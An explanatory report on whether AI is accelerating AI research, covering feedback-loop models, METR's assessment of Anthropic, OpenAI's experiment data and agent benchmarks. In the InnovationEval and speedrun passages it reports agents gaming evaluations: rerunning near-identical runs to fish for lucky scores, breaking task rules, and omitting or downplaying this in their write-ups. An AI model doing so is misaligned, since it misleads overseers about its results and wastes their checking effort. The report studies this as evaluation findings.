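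- **Twice the chips allowed twice as many useful experiments.** If only near-frontier experiments are useful, new chips may not have increased their number, because frontier runs grew as well. Fixed hardware would then take nothing away, and the condition in the product form would become gA > gL, which holds at 3 times a year. The near-frontier argument therefore lowers θ but also makes the past growth of hardware less important.

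- **Software progress did not depend on larger training runs.** If it did, gA should include only the part that would have happened on fixed hardware. Applying Davidson's 9/16 correction reduces 10 times a year to 3.7, and the condition fails. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless until training compute catches up with them. They add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because compute was growing, and could look for methods suited to small runs if it stopped.

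- **Pass-through stays the same.** θ cancels only if it has the same value before and after automation. At 10 times a year, a fall of 0.3 is enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown. Such a fall could happen if experiments came to consist mostly of rollouts, or if gains in hardware utilization ran out. At 3 times a year, θ would have to rise by more than 0.7 to produce acceleration.

- **The returns to research stay constant.** They must eventually fall as software approaches its limits, so a loop that meets the condition today can still slow down later.

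- **The loop has no minimum duration.** In the equations, improvements feed back into research immediately. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers the time needed to go once around the loop, called the generation time. If each generation took half as long as the last, starting at six months, an unlimited number could fit into one year. If every generation took six months, only two could, however large the improvement in each. Progress could still accelerate with a fixed generation time, but it could not approach infinity at a finite date, as the simple model predicts when its condition holds.

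## What laboratories and automated researchers showed in 2026

The estimates in the last section come mostly from public records of past models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released some evidence from their internal research, while METR and Epoch AI tested how much progress AI agents could make on a limited budget.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up research at the company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including results for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic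 but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic could refuse requests for information and redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

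The main evidence in the public version comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

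*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, reports that excluding the latest unreleased models lowers the estimated acceleration to about 1.7-fold. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for this gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9-fold acceleration would be an artefact of that low starting point.

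Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace, though it would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Progress could be slower on work without clear answers.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence about AI's share and thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, some estimated a speedup of as much as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. According to EconoTimes, METR also found that AI systems had yet to carry out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

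### How much faster researchers would have to work

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out the size of that increase in two steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The first step separates software progress from growth in training compute. Both increase effective compute, so if only software progress speeds up, it has to more than double for the total growth rate to double. For example, if training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold, software has to progress about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

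The second step separates labour from experiments, which Cotra assumes matter equally. If experiment compute follows its old trend, the pace of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate for today to about 10 times, but calls it very uncertain.

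That result is close to the highest answers in the staff polls, but it depends on the assumption about experiment compute. If Anthropic increased its research compute in step with the help from AI, labour would need to be only 2 to 3 times as productive at the start.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But this does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute as a cause.

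### Tadepalli's case for research compute

On November 28, Tadepalli argued that research compute explains much of what METR credits to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, the laboratory has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, which also speeds up progress.

The argument uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. If research compute stays the same, an extra chip-hour becomes K^0.55 times as valuable, since more ideas are waiting for it. If chip-hours cost the same however many the laboratory uses, it should keep adding them until research compute has also grown K-fold. The pace of progress then rises by a factor of

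K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this increase and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, accordingly divides METR's 80% into 44 percentage points for AI and 36 for research compute. The remaining 20% of the acceleration comes from other causes. If these shares apply to the logarithm of the 1.9-fold speedup, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of only about 1.3.

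Tadepalli concedes that the assumption of a constant price for compute is probably false. Anthropic has to buy or rent more chips, or divert them from training and paying customers, and each further chip-hour may cost more than the last. Anthropic would then add less compute, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. According to Barlark, AI's share reaches 80% if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. If labour and compute are complements, the share stays below 75% even if that cost quadruples.

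AI's share would also be higher if Anthropic had been slow to move compute into research. For the share to reach 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the profitable adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because the division of compute is one of the decisions that leading laboratories watch most closely. Assuming that labour matters far more than compute, with a split of about 90 to 10, would also favour METR's figure, but Epoch AI's estimates of research spending point to a labour exponent below 0.55.

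The next table applies the product formula to these cases. The last column leaves 20% of the speedup to other causes, as METR does.

| Assumption | AI's share of the joint effect of AI and research compute | AI's share of the whole speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Labour exponent of one third, from spending shares | 33% | 27% |
| Tadepalli's main case | 55% | 44% |
| Cost of additional compute rises 2.5-fold per doubling | 80% | 64% |
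| Anthropic made 30% of the profitable adjustment | 80% | 64% |
| Labour exponent of 0.9 | 90% | 72% |
| No additional research compute, or AI gets the credit for it | 100% | 80% |

In this calculation, the thresholds for rising costs and slow adjustment attribute to AI 80% of the joint effect, which is 64% of the whole speedup. Only the last row has METR's full figure.

Tadepalli suggests that METR may have meant the second version of that row, which credits AI with the effect of the added compute because Anthropic would not have wanted that compute without AI. This is a reasonable way to count what AI caused at a company that can buy more chips, but it is wrong for a laboratory with fixed hardware, whose researchers would become more productive but would not get more chips.

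The split is deduced from what Anthropic had reason to do, so Anthropic's research compute may have grown by more or less than the formula implies. Some of METR's interviews fit the argument. One researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", and others talked about trying many more experiments at once.

METR also expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this, but simply because Anthropic can keep adding research compute. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so it is hard to tell how much the forecast depends on new chips rather than on experiments that need less compute. Without that analysis, the forecast is weak evidence about a laboratory whose stock of chips has stopped growing.

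### OpenAI's data on experiments

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments than before. They used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

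The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, tracks three outputs: research experiments, lines of code changed, and scores on OpenAI's own capabilities index. It also compares the company's use of agents with its spending on human labour.

More experiments per researcher could come from either side of this equation:

experiments per researcher = chip-hours per researcher ÷ chip-hours per experiment

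If each researcher runs three times as many experiments as a year ago, but also has three times as many chip-hours, the average experiment takes as much compute as before. If the chip-hours per researcher have stayed the same, the average experiment takes a third as much compute, which may be the reduction that Davidson's argument relies on. Researchers may also be running smaller tests, because an agent can now write the code for minor ideas that nobody would have bothered to try before. Those tests may be worth running, but better algorithms are not the reason they use less compute.

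The rise at OpenAI therefore shows that agents have removed some of the labour of starting an experiment, but not that experiments need less compute. Growth in the company's stock of chips could explain much of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these activity measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Rediscovering a method with 3,000 chip-hours

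Laboratory data reflect the combined effects of people, agents and a growing supply of chips, but tests of agents working alone can hold the budget constant. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), measures whether an agent can come up with a training method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. That paper introduced SDPO, one of the self-distillation methods described earlier.

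Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to each invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline. The agents had to choose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, all without internet access. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, worth $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That was less than the budget for a single preliminary run in the reinforcement-learning study by Khatri and colleagues, so the agents had little room for large tests.

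On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from doing things the task's rules didn't allow. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents used part of their compute to make their results look better. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their working notes show that they knew the improvement was not real. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own entirely. The feedback-loop model counts only useful experiments, and runs like these use up chips without adding to research. People must also spend time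 checking the results.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the test. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so their results do not show whether they could have invented the method. Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with an idea and carrying it out are both still obstacles.

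The test covers only one method so far, and SDPO is an imperfect basis for comparison because it lowered scores on new problems when Adhinarta and colleagues retested it. Epoch AI also notes that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done. The 15% result therefore reflects two models at one point in time, on a small budget, and is weak evidence of how a laboratory's best internal systems perform with far more compute.

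### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon, introduced in July, is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would make the same improvement. The agent achieves more per dollar than the person below that budget, and less above it. The budget includes the agent's tokens, the person's wages and the compute for experiments.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. Its estimate of 16 hours of labour for each 1% improvement comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. If people make steady progress at that rate, the horizon is the amount x at which

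agent's improvement in % = x ÷ 2,500

An agent with a horizon of $3,000 has therefore made the training run about 1.2% faster by the time it has spent that much. It may find more improvements after that, but a person would find them for less money.

METR gave agents continuous access to four machines with H100 chips and had them start from the record of 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, the agents had horizons between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final code, so they had only selected lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements. METR estimated that the competition's maintainer would accept about 70% of their changes.

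Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If the share is 80%, halving the compute needed per experiment would cut the total cost by 40%. METR expected even a large reduction in the agents' costs to make little difference to the horizon or to the best speedup they reached. The agents found most of their improvements early and then ran out of good ideas.

The conclusion may not hold for newer agents. Models have improved since July, and Claude Fable 5 found much larger gains in Prime Intellect's version of the task. METR's setup was also inefficient, since constant access to the chips encouraged the agents to run many experiments of little value. The measure leaves out people working with agents, which is how laboratories do most of their research.

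### What a test of the loop would need

None of these results show what happens when the supply of hardware stops growing. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute budget grows about fourfold a year. If it kept to that rate throughout METR's study period, it grew rapidly in both of the periods METR compared: about ninefold between March 2024 and October 2025, when progress was slower, and another fourfold in the year when progress was faster.

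With Greenblatt's exponents, four times as much research compute raises research output 1.9-fold. If chips stopped arriving and that expansion ended, AI would have to multiply the productivity of research labour by about 3.1 every year just to replace its contribution. This assumes that research keeps a constant share of the budget and that the price of compute does not change.

The progress of smaller laboratories is poor evidence of what a laboratory could achieve with fixed hardware. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did, according to Epoch AI. But developers with less compute can copy methods and distil models from those with more, so their progress partly depends on other companies' compute.

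The tests of agents did have fixed budgets, but they were too small to show the feedback. In METR's speedrun test, each real improvement made the agent's later experiments slightly faster. But a gain of a few percent is too small to visibly change how many ideas an agent can try, and none of the improvements went into building a better agent.

A direct measurement of the pass-through θ would need three growth rates from one laboratory over the same period. If hardware and software both affect the number of useful experiments, then in logarithms

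θ = (growth in useful experiments − growth in research compute) ÷ growth in software efficiency

Suppose, as an invented example, that research compute and software efficiency both grow fourfold in a year. The number of useful experiments would then show the pass-through as follows.

| Growth in useful experiments | Chip-hours per useful experiment | Implied θ |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Up by a third | −0.2 |
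| 4× | Unchanged | 0 |
| 8× | Halved | 0.5 |
| 16× | Down by three quarters | 1 |

If a laboratory reported an eightfold increase in experiments, two of the three doublings would come from new chips, so the increase would be weaker evidence for Davidson's argument than it seems.

OpenAI's data on research experiments are the closest published measurement, because they track the quantity that the pass-through describes. Estimating θ would also require OpenAI to publish its research compute for the same months, the kind of information in Anthropic's measure of compute allocation. The count of experiments would need to separate small tests from near-frontier experiments and leave out repeats that teach researchers nothing. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor its measures, so a series covering more than one week may become available.

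A cap on research compute would provide a cleaner test. The AI Futures Project has proposed one, and Barlark reports that Tadepalli's argument makes the idea more attractive. A laboratory already using all the chip-hours the cap allowed could run more experiments only by using fewer chip-hours for each one.
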